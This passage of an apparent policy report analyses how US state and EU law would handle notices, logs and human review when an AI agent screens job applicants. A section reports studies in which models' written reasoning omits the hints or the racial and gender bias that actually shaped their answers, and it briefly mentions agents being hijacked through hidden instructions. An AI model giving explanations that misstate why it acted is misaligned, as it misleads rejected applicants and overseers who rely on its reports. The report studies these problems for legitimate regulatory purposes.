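Under these rules, the dispute over the restaurant-review tool is between the employer and the agent's seller. The tool's owner is not part of it because nobody intended its product for hiring. The seller will say that it never intended that use either. But under the act, how a product was "configured" matters as well as what the developer intended, and an agent configured to find its own tools was working as configured even when it found a bad one. That should be enough to keep the seller in the case, although no court has yet had reason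 to decide the question.

These liability rules may matter sooner than the disclosure duties. The federal court order in xAI's case restrains the attorney general, who doesn't bring most discrimination claims. It doesn't stop an applicant from suing over a decision made on or after 1 January 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

Colorado's section doesn't make clear whether it creates new liability for vendors. The words "may be held liable" suggest that it does, but the act creates no new private right to sue. A vendor will argue that anti-discrimination law binds employers and that selling software doesn't make it an employer. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the leading test of that argument.

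Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

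Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. She let the case continue because Workday could be directly liable as an agent of employers if his allegations were true. The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents, in the older legal sense of people or firms that act on another's behalf. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional hiring function of deciding whom to reject and whom to move forward.

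Workday had warned that this theory would cover every maker of office software. Lin distinguished programs that apply an employer's criteria by rote, such as a spreadsheet that filters applicants by a rule the employer typed, from programs that take part in the decision, such as software that recommends some candidates and rejects others. She also saw no reason to treat a delegated decision differently because software made it instead of a person, since employers could otherwise avoid discrimination law by automating.

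On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other people with similar claims join. The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday had told her that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July 2025 she ruled that the collective also includes people whom employers screened with HiredScore, a product Workday bought after Mobley sued. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a different technology. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

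Her distinction fits the hiring example closely. The seller of the AI agent looks more like a legal agent than Workday does, because its product closes files and allocates interviews without waiting for a recruiter. The product applied the 48-hour limit by rote if the employer typed it into the instructions, but took part in the decision if the model chose it. The case for treating the assessment company as a legal agent is weaker, because it returned scores and another firm's software determined how they were used. The case is weaker still for the model developer, because the employer delegated nothing to it and may not know its name.

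The theory works badly for a tool that an AI agent finds by itself. Legal agency requires both sides to agree that one will act for the other, and the restaurant-review company agreed only to rate some text. An AI agent can't agree on anyone's behalf as a legal agent would, because the law doesn't treat a program as a person. The employer's permission to use outside tools might count as its consent, but the tool's owner must also have consented to act for the employer.

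The Mobley ruling came from a trial judge in California, and other courts don't have to follow it. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that job applicants can't sue under the federal age statute over a neutral practice that disadvantages older people. Mobley's reasoning about agency would still apply there to race and disability claims. The applicants in Richmond have no right to a notice from anyone, but that reasoning offers them a way to sue the company whose software rejected them, if they can find out which company it was.

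## Explaining, recording and appealing an outcome built up over many steps

An applicant can't challenge her rejection until she knows what happened to her file. Colorado requires firms to tell her in two stages. A firm must first give advance notice that it uses covered ADMT, which can be a general notice posted near the application form. It must provide most of the detail only after an adverse outcome. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's advance notice must also explain how the technology works, what part a human plays and how the firm would decide about people who opt out.

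### What a rejected applicant receives in Colorado

A deployer must give the applicant an account of the decision and the technology's role in it within thirty days. The account must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data used. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells her so.

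The Colorado General Assembly left reasons off this list. The Colorado Department of Law added them in its August draft, which required each notice to give the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity". A firm could not simply cite its internal standards or policies, a restriction that federal Regulation B has long placed on lenders. If a score was among the reasons, the firm would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. It would also have to describe the role of any human reviewers and other automated systems. The 50 people who were assessed but not invited would therefore learn about the agent and the outside assessment tool.

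Under the same draft, a deployer fails to comply if it can't explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or can't accurately explain the principal reasons. Even a timely, well-written notice would break this rule if the firm had guessed at the reasons. Lawmakers authorized the department to set standards for describing the technology's role. An employer might object that the statute requires only that description, but it is hard to describe the role software played in a rejection without saying why it led there.

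The draft had a gap for employers that use background reports. A firm that had to send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act could add information about the system and the applicant's rights to that notice and leave out the reasons for the decision. Lenders would still have to give reasons under a different federal statute, but employers have no such duty. If the assessment company's scores counted as consumer reports, the 50 rejected applicants could receive a federal notice with the company's name but no explanation of why they were rejected.

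In October the department moved the disclosures from Rule 6 to Rule 7 and the applicant's rights from Rule 7 to Rule 8. The numbers seem to have changed again by adoption, since the presumption of influence was Rule 6.1 in October and is Rule 6.2 in the text that Staney quotes. Crenshaw shows that the October version kept two of the more demanding requirements, to name each data source and to disclose final scores and rankings. He asked the department to drop the requirement to disclose scores, because people could use them to work out how a proprietary model operates. That is a real risk with fraud scores, which people may try to beat by applying repeatedly, but the objection is weaker when a job applicant is told her score once.

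Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft, raised the opposite worry, that a notice can be too general to dispute. An applicant who reads that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to check. If she reads that the system counted four months of relevant experience against a minimum of twelve, she can dispute the count or how the employer applied the minimum. The August draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason, which is closer to the general notice than to the detailed one.

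### A notice for one of the 110

Suppose that the Denver agent wrote to an applicant on Monday 4 January 2027 and closed her file two days later. Under the statute and the August draft, the employer might send her this:

> We closed your application on 6 January 2027 because it was incomplete. Your CV gave no end date for your most recent job. An AI agent noticed this, emailed you on 4 January to ask for the date, and closed your file when it had received no reply after 48 hours. Our instructions to the agent set that limit, and missing it led to automatic closure. No employee read your application, and nobody assessed whether you could do the job. We would need the end date to consider you, and you can send it with a request for review by a person. You can also ask for the personal data we used and correct anything that is wrong. The page linked below explains how, and gives the agent's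 name, version and developer and the sources of your data.

It takes less than a minute to read, but the employer needs records from several systems to know that it is true.

| Statement in the notice | Record the employer needs | How the statement could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The CV gave no end date | The file as the agent read it | The date was in an image that the agent couldn't read |
| The agent emailed her | The message, address and delivery status | The message bounced |
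| It received no reply | Everything that arrived in those 48 hours, in every queue | She replied, and the agent filed her answer under general questions |
| The employer's instructions set the limit | The instructions in force on 4 January | The model chose 48 hours for her and five days for someone else |
| No employee read the application | A log of who opened the file | A recruiter opened it and moved on |
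| The agent's version | The model and settings on both days | The vendor replaced the model on 5 January |

The statute does not list these records, but it requires a deployer to keep whatever is reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for three years after the decision. Its examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks, which describe the software rather than what it did to anyone. The August draft set out detailed records only for human reviews, including the reviewer's training, the evidence available and a written justification. The need to log an agent's steps follows indirectly from the duty to explain them. The law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned in its subtitle that the rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest, and for agents much of that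 work would be logging.

An ordinary log may record every action the agent took and still have no entry for the 200 applicants whom the agent never sent for assessment, because the tool call that submits the other 90 files lists only those 90. To explain the outcome for the 200, the employer would have to record which files the agent compared and on what basis it chose.

A developer must give the deployer the information it reasonably needs for its notices, say when it is withholding something, and report material updates within a reasonable time. The August draft added that developers should, where appropriate, include instructions for finding the primary factors behind an individual output. For a scoring tool, that might mean a list of the inputs that lowered the score. The seller of an agent can't write such a list in advance, because the reasons depend on which steps the agent takes when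 it runs, so the best the seller can do is build an agent that records those steps.

### When the thirty days begin

The employer has until 5 February to send the notice if closing the file was the decision, or until 14 February if it decided only when it finished hiring on 15 January. The August draft counted notice as given when the firm sent the message, but it had no rule for when a decision occurs.

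The 200 have more possible dates. Suppose the agent picked its 90 on 5 January, gave out the last interview slot on 8 January and stopped when the post closed on 15 January. The 200 could have lost their chance on any of these days. An employer that sends all its notices between 15 January and 4 February meets the deadline whichever date counts. It also avoids telling someone on 6 January that she has been rejected when the agent may still go back to the queue on 12 January because ten interviewees have withdrawn.

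This approach fails when a vacancy never closes. A hospital may recruit nurses all year, using an agent that searches the applications whenever a ward needs someone. If each search counted as a decision about everyone the agent passed over, a nurse could receive a dozen notices about the same application. If no search counted as a decision, she would receive no notice, and the hospital could hold her file for years without owing her an explanation. The hospital could let applications expire after, say, 90 days and treat the expiry as the decision, but the statute doesn't require this.

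### Correcting data and asking for a person

In Colorado, an applicant can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. For the applicant in the sample notice, "no reply" is such a fact, so she can have it corrected if she did answer and the agent misfiled her message, even though the missing date itself is not false. One of the 50 can't dispute a low score directly, but she can correct an error in the CV that the assessment company used to calculate it.

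Changing an entry near the start of a chain doesn't correct the steps that followed. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defined reconsideration as performing the decision process again with the correct data. An employer that used a scoring tool can run it again. But the agent's choices depended on 399 other files and on the number of interview slots left at the time. If the employer restarts the process for one person in February, she reaches an assessment stage with no interviews left to offer. The employer could compare her new score with the lowest score that earned a slot, but that works only if scores alone decided who got one.

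Time is a bigger obstacle, because the draft gave firms 45 days to complete a review and asked them to suspend the outcome in the meantime "where possible". If the applicant receives her notice on 5 February and replies that day, the employer can answer as late as 22 March, two months after it filled the five jobs. The act does not require it to hold one open. The right to a review is more useful to someone who has lost a public benefit, because an agency can restore payments and pay the arrears.

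Under the August draft, a firm that refused human review as commercially unreasonable had to prove that it was, using factors such as the harm, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. Even without that presumption, the employer would struggle to show that reading one CV costs too much. Ogletree described the draft as expanding the right to human review, with more emphasis on the reviewer's independence. Crenshaw objected in October that the provision was still more prescriptive than the statute.

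Two parts of the August draft conflict when applied to the 110. In one example, a store's system refuses a customer a credit card because her score is below the minimum, and the reviewer confirms the refusal after checking only that the system worked properly. By that reasoning, a reviewer could check that 48 hours had passed and leave the file closed. But the draft's provision on incomplete applications implies that the firm must accept the missing information once the applicant asks for review. That provision should prevail because it deals directly with the applicant's situation, and a review that only confirmed the timing would be worthless to the applicant.

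The draft also barred ADMT from assisting in the review. That is a sensible protection against one model approving another's work, but an agent's log can run to thousands of lines. If reviewers aren't allowed to use software to find the relevant lines, they will need a log designed for people to read.

### Logs and explanations in Munich

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that firms can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Article 26, the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

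Article 12 doesn't define "event", and it gives detailed minimum requirements for log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use. A provider of a hiring agent could therefore log each tool call and leave out the text that led to it. The words "under its control" create another gap, because the assessment company keeps its own logs and the model developer may keep others. The GDPR also requires the employer in Munich to delete personal data it no longer needs, and German employers commonly delete rejected applicants' files after about six months.

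Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a listed high-risk system's output significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Digital Omnibus delayed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define that class are delayed until December 2027, so an applicant who relied on it today would probably fail.

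She can already use the GDPR's right of access, which covers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that cost about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer couldn't afford it. The customer asked how the check had produced that result, and the dispute went through several Austrian authorities and courts before it reached the Court of Justice.

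The Court held that the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The firm could instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

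This means an employer cannot just export the agent's log and send it. The Munich applicant needs to know that the agent closed her file because a date was missing, and that it would have kept the file open if the date had been there. The employer normally has one month from her request to tell her. Because the period runs from the request, nobody has to identify when the decision was made, but she has to know enough to make the request.

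### Opting out in Richmond

Virginia's privacy act lets people opt out of profiling but gives them no right to an explanation of it afterward. If a tenant opts out, a large landlord must stop profiling her for its housing decision. She can also see and correct her data, but the landlord does not have to give reasons for the decision or have a person review it.

An opt-out suits a single score, because the landlord can choose not to calculate it. When an agent acts in many steps, the landlord has to remove the applicant's file before the first evaluation or undo whatever followed. If her request arrives after the agent has ranked 400 rental applications, deleting her rank won't add her to the people already invited to viewings. The act gives the landlord 45 days to respond and allows one 45-day extension, by which time the flat will usually have a tenant.

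Virginia's vetoed bill would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how the system contributed to them. Deployers would also have had to offer a chance to correct data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

### Whether an agent's records show why it acted

A log of tool calls is good evidence of what an agent did, but much weaker evidence of why. Suppose the agent writes to one applicant about a missing date but infers the date for another. "Your application was incomplete" is true of both applicants, so it doesn't explain why the agent treated them differently. The obvious place to look for an explanation is the reasoning that many models write before they act.

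*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how far such text can be trusted. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so an employer can't assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one.

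*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a similar problem in hiring. The researchers had several commercial and open models screen résumés. Once they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favored Black over white candidates and women over men, even when they could infer race only from clues such as a college. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so an employer that copied it into its notices would have given many applicants a plausible but false explanation.

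Some evidence is more positive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues that a model could use only by working through them in writing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it reported that the models almost always revealed what they were doing. A hiring agent's written reasoning is therefore probably more reliable for a complicated comparison of work histories than for a quick impression from a name or writing style. Discrimination law is most concerned with the quick impressions. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

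Employers may also find it hard to learn what an agent records before they buy it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined public information about 30 widely used agents. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of them. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Paying customers may receive more information, but a small employer choosing between products will mostly see what the researchers saw.

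A better method is to change one fact and run the agent again, which also produces the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested. Because an agent can act differently each time, a single rerun proves little. The employer could run the applicant's file 20 times as she submitted it and 20 times with the date added. If the agent keeps the file open in 3 of the first 20 runs and 19 of the second 20, the missing date is very probably the reason. If the figures are 11 and 13, the outcome has some other cause and the notice is wrong.

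The test requires the same model, instructions and tool results as on the original day, and vendors often retire a model before Colorado's three-year record-keeping period ends. It is also harder to apply to the 200, because the agent chose among 290 files, so the employer would have to rerun the whole selection. Still, an employer could run the test for the few people who ask, and could test a sample in advance to see whether its standard reasons hold up.

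### How the duty to explain could limit agents

An employer doesn't know in advance which steps a court will treat as decisions, or which outputs will turn out to have mattered. To be able to explain any rejection, it has to prepare to explain all 360. It also has to avoid vendors that can't supply reasons, which Fisher Phillips warned about. For agents, the duty to explain could therefore have more effect than the definitions, because employers have to prepare for it before anyone has settled what the definitions mean.

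The easiest response is to give the agent less freedom. The employer can move the 48-hour limit into ordinary code, restrict the agent to a fixed list of tools, and require it to record a reason for every file when it selects 90. Each change makes the notice easier to write, and some would be good for applicants. But an employer can explain "we assessed the first 90 complete applications" in a sentence, while a careful comparison of 290 people is hard to explain accurately. A strict duty could lead employers to choose the cruder method because it is easier to defend.

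SIFMA asked in September for less prescriptive notices that match existing federal ones. This change would cut costs for banks, which already have systems for giving reasons, but would also make it easier to send a standard phrase that nobody has checked against the agent's behavior.

Enforcement will determine how strong the pressure is. Colorado's consumer protection statute allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so 360 missing notices could in theory cost the employer $7.2 million. The sixty-day cure period and the federal court order make such a penalty unlikely for now, so a discrimination suit is the more immediate risk. The applicant's lawyer can demand the logs, and if they point to a different reason from the one in the notice, the employer will have to defend the reason it gave.

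## Ways to write the rules for chains of actions

Regulators and lawmakers could settle many of these doubts without waiting for a court. A regulator can explain the existing wording with examples, or count everything an agent produces about one person as a single output. A legislature can base the duties on what happens to the applicant, or on what the employer allows its agent to do. It can also leave the problem to general law, such as discrimination law. The table applies each approach to the 360 Denver applicants who never reached the recruiter.

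| Approach | How many of the 360 it covers | Ordinary software it also catches | Main cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and examples | 160, or all 360 if the agent compared applicants | Older systems that close files by a fixed rule | A notice for each person covered |
| One output per person | The same | Calendars and databases that feed the agent | Linking every tool's records to each applicant |
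| Outcome for the applicant | 360, plus the 35 interviewed and turned down | All of it, and hiring on paper | 395 notices |
| The agent's permissions | 360 | Office assistants that can open applications | A full record from the first day |
| General law | Only those with a legal claim | Any software, if it causes unlawful harm | Bias testing and lawsuits |

### Guidance and examples

The European Commission has so far taken the first approach, since its FAQ treats the AI Act's existing definitions as sufficient for agents. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) asked Colorado for more examples of consequential decisions, including layoff rankings and eligibility for remote work, and for a statement that the list is not complete, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America*.

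An example for agents could read: "An employer's AI agent closes an application because the applicant did not supply a date. The employer has made a consequential decision with an adverse outcome, even if nobody assessed the applicant." That would settle how the rules treat the 110. The 50 barely need an example, because they resemble the 77 people in the August draft. Another example could cover the 200 if the agent compared their files with those of the 90 it chose. If it took files in order of arrival, no example could cover the 200, because the statute requires a decision about a person.

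The example would also catch an older recruiting system that closes incomplete files after a fixed period, because Colorado's definition of ADMT doesn't depend on AI. The department could limit the example to deadlines that a model sets, but employers could then avoid it by typing the deadline into the agent's instructions. They could also avoid the example by having the agent leave incomplete files open.

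This approach takes the least work of any that gives applicants something new. Checking 160 notices against the agent's records would take about 13 hours at five minutes each.

Guidance has limited force, however, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges. Technical standards may not be enough either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, which concluded that the standards in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

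Regulators in both places can also make binding rules. According to the Colorado Department of Law (2026), the attorney general may make rules on every part of the act, including parts where the legislature didn't require any. Rules that stay within the statute bind firms. The European Commission can add uses to the Annex III list and change the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3) through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It could, for instance, deny the exemption for procedural tasks to any system that can end a person's application. It is also preparing guidelines on Article 25 that could settle whether a recruiter's single prompt makes her employer a provider.

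### One output per person

The Commission's draft guidelines already combine linked components when they classify a product. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives the example of several agents supplying data to a decision-making system.

Colorado would need a similar rule for outputs about one person. It could define "ADMT output" to include "all output about the same individual from one system, or from systems that pass results to each other, before the outcome". The applicant who fell from 85th to 93rd because of eight small flaws could then point to a single output. So could someone whom three scoring companies each marked down, but not by enough to decide the outcome alone.

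However, the rule adds nobody to the 160. The 110 and the 50 in that group each lost their chance at one identifiable step, and if the agent only worked through a queue, it produced no output about the 200 to combine. To cover the 200, the definition would have to include output about the people who filled the available places.

A rule that combines outputs also covers software that doesn't evaluate anyone. The calendar that reported 40 free slots and the database that supplied the applicants' files both contributed to the result for all 90 assessed applicants. A drafter could exclude tools that only store or pass on facts, but it would then be unclear whether the exclusion applies to an agent that summarizes a CV before passing it on.

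The employer's main task would be matching records from different companies to the same applicant. It would need only one notice per person, however many of the agent's 390 requests concerned her. In the EU, combining components may save some vendors money. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. If that estimate holds for hiring software, a vendor with four high-risk modules would pay €95,400 to €161,600 to assess them separately. A vendor whose modules would otherwise be exempt would instead take on the full cost of compliance.

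An employer could avoid the rule by having a person transfer results between the systems. If an employee copies one agent's list into a second agent without reading it, the systems no longer "pass results to each other". To prevent this, the definition would have to cover results that people transfer unchanged.

A supplier might object that it shouldn't answer for a combination it never saw. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, raise the same problem about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code recognizes risks that emerge only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful, but gives no guidance on whether the model's provider is responsible for them. Lawmakers could meet the supplier's objection by placing the combined duty on the deployer alone. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue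 for moving oversight to "the orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and tools. In the hiring example, that layer is the hiring agent, so oversight would focus on the employer and the agent's seller, not on the suppliers of its tools.

### The outcome for the applicant

Regulation B already requires US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, however they made the decision. A version for hiring might read: "An employer must tell every applicant it does not hire at which stage the application ended, why, and whether a person read it. An application that receives no answer within 60 days counts as refused." This rule covers all 360 without anyone having to find out how the agent picked its 90 files. The 60-day clause extends it to employers that leave weak applications open instead of rejecting them.

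Under this rule, a café owner who picks one waiter from 80 paper CVs would also owe 79 explanations. Lawmakers could limit the duty to employers that use AI in hiring, but they would then have to decide whether using AI to check the spelling of a job advertisement counts. The Denver employer would send 395 notices, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each, but it could stop paying lawyers to work out which outputs materially influenced its decision on each applicant.

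California has enacted a narrower rule that is triggered by the outcome. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies when an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human must "corroborate" the output, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a requirement for employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff.

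Dismissal is a good trigger because it ends a job the worker already had, so there is rarely doubt that it happened. None of the 360 would benefit, since they never had the job. If California extended the ban to hiring, the Denver agent could no longer close the 110 files or pass over the 50 by itself. An employer could still have someone corroborate a list of 110 names in a minute, so the ban's effect would depend largely on what corroboration requires. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), CalChamber opposed the bill for what it called "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The complaint seems fair on this point.

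The groups led by EPIC want Colorado to go further and let the affected person's perception, rather than the deployer's decision, determine whether an outcome is adverse. This would stop an employer from describing a rejection as "closed as incomplete". But EPIC, CFA and Fairplay also suggest that a person loses some self-determination even when software gives her an alternative as good as the one a human would have chosen. On that view, the five people who got jobs might also have a complaint. A drafter could prevent the relabelling without going that far by asking whether a reasonable applicant would think her chance was gone.

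Employers would be quick to point out a weakness in the comparison with lending. A bank can lend to everyone who qualifies, so a refusal usually has a reason specific to the borrower. An employer with five jobs and 400 applicants has to turn down 395 people even if all of them are excellent, and for many the only true reason is that others were slightly better. Supporters of the rule can answer that it is still worth knowing at what stage an applicant was rejected and whether a person read the application. An applicant who learns that nobody opened her file knows that no person judged her ability.

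### The agent's permissions

An employer has to decide what its agent can open and change before the agent does anything. Lawmakers could attach duties to that choice: "A firm that lets an AI agent read job applications, directly or through another system, and select among applicants or change their status must record every application within the agent's reach and what became of it." This rule would cover the 200 applicants even if the agent never opened their files, because it could have. The employer would also know from the start that it has to post a notice. Under the current act, a recruiter's prompt can create that duty when it is too late to meet it.

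Most people who recommend such controls present them as good practice or as ways to comply with existing law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* tells providers to begin with an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, presents The Future Society's work matching governance measures for agents to articles of the AI Act. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a paper about a platform that hosts agents, comes closest to a new legal duty by proposing that every hosted agent should have a log that nobody can alter and a way to pass a matter to a human.

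Computer security offers a simpler test. The Digital Transformation Playbook, a podcast, attributes a "rule of two" for agents to Spain's data protection authority. In the version Meta engineers published in 2025, an agent without human supervision should do at most two of three things: process input from untrusted sources, access private data or sensitive systems, and change records or communicate externally. The hiring agent would need supervision because it does all three, since it reads strangers' CVs, holds their data, and sends messages and closes files. But the rule is meant to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent through hidden instructions, and the agent could close 110 files without being hijacked.

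A permissions rule would cover the office assistant that archived eleven job applications while clearing a manager's inbox, but also thousands of assistants that could do the same and never will. A company could keep its assistants outside the rule, and prevent such accidents, by storing job applications in a mailbox the assistants can't open. A less scrupulous employer might give its agent read-only access and run an ordinary script that closes every file the agent doesn't mention. The words "directly or through another system" don't prevent this because they concern how the agent reads, so the rule would need to treat the script's closures as the agent's.

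The main objection to basing duties on an agent's access is that access shows only what the agent could do, so firms pay to comply before anyone has been harmed. That cost would be serious if access triggered every duty, but it is much smaller if access triggers only record-keeping, and explanations and review are required once someone loses an opportunity. Colorado has already removed the most expensive duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments among the parts of the 2024 act that lawmakers dropped.

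### Bills that define an agent

A permissions rule has to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. Otherwise, a nightly backup of the applicant database would need its own compliance file. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) named agentic AI as an emerging issue for state legislatures in 2026. California's SB 1106 is the most developed attempt at a definition. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, compares several versions, which give different results for the hiring agent and for the general assistant that a recruiter told to "sort these applicants".

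| Version | Main requirement | Hiring agent | Assistant told to sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| June text | "Stochastic" AI that plans, acts and can leave its own network | Probably covered | Excluded if it only answers prompts and has no outside access |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | "Multiple coordinated AI agents" with any one of several abilities | Doubtful if it works alone | Probably not covered |
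| Committee staff's suggestion | One or more agents that break down tasks, adapt and act | Covered | Unclear |
| July text | AI that pursues multistep goals, adjusts to results and acts in the world | Covered | Excluded on the same terms as in June |

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, objected that "stochastic" (involving chance in the output) describes today's language models but would miss agents built in other ways, and that the June text required all three abilities at once. The committee's staff agreed that the text was "neither simple nor broad". They argued that a general definition should describe what a system does and that legislators should narrow it in each later statute, since they find it easier to narrow a definition than to widen one.

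Even the July text doesn't cover the assistant if it only answers prompts and can't reach an outside network. Yet a recruiter could use it to sort 400 people with much the same effect as the hiring agent. Lawmakers can therefore use a definition of agents to add duties for them, but applicants would lose protection if that definition replaced Colorado's test of use.

SB 1106 would have added agents to an inventory of the state's own systems and to an analysis of threats to critical infrastructure, but it wouldn't have given applicants any rights. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) records that an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August, and the session ended that month. The Senate had passed the bill 39–0 in May, but it concerned data brokers then, as its entry in FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* indicates, so the vote isn't evidence of support for regulating agents. A second California bill,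 SB 1159, went to the governor on 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159*. It mentions "autonomous agents" only to clarify that they are not persons or members of the public under the state's transparency laws.

### General law

Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill partly because he thought existing law already protected people. Relying on existing law requires no definition of a decision, an output or an agent. A rejected applicant has to show discrimination, deception or some other recognized wrong, whether the rejection came from an agent, a spreadsheet or a manager.

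Lawmakers can still remove obstacles to such claims. One example is AB 316, a California statute of October 2025 that Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* lists as "Artificial intelligence: defenses". It prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault. If Colorado had the same rule, the Denver employer couldn't answer a discrimination claim by saying that the agent chose the 48-hour limit by itself.

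General law covers few of the 360 rejected applicants. In the example where three cuts each pass women at 92% of the rate for men, two or three women miss an interview because of the combined bias. The others may have been rejected because of a bounced email or their place in a queue, and discrimination law has no remedy for bad luck unrelated to a protected trait. Consumer protection law might cover more of them if the employer's website promised that a person reads every application, but an employer can remove that promise.

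The employer does not have to write any notices, although a careful one will test its agent for bias. It can further reduce its risk by telling applicants as little as possible. Its agent could even hold rejections until office hours, so that applicants don't get them in the middle of the night as Mobley did. EPIC and its allies think disclosure is what makes existing laws usable.

A defender of general law can reply that courts compel disclosure once a case begins, and that notifying hundreds of people is a costly way to find the few with a claim. General law can also work better than Colorado's act for the 200. An employer that assesses only the first 90 complete applications may screen out people who need more time to apply because of a disability. Disability law can apply to that method without a separate decision about each person, but those people would first have to learn that the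 agent had stopped at 90.
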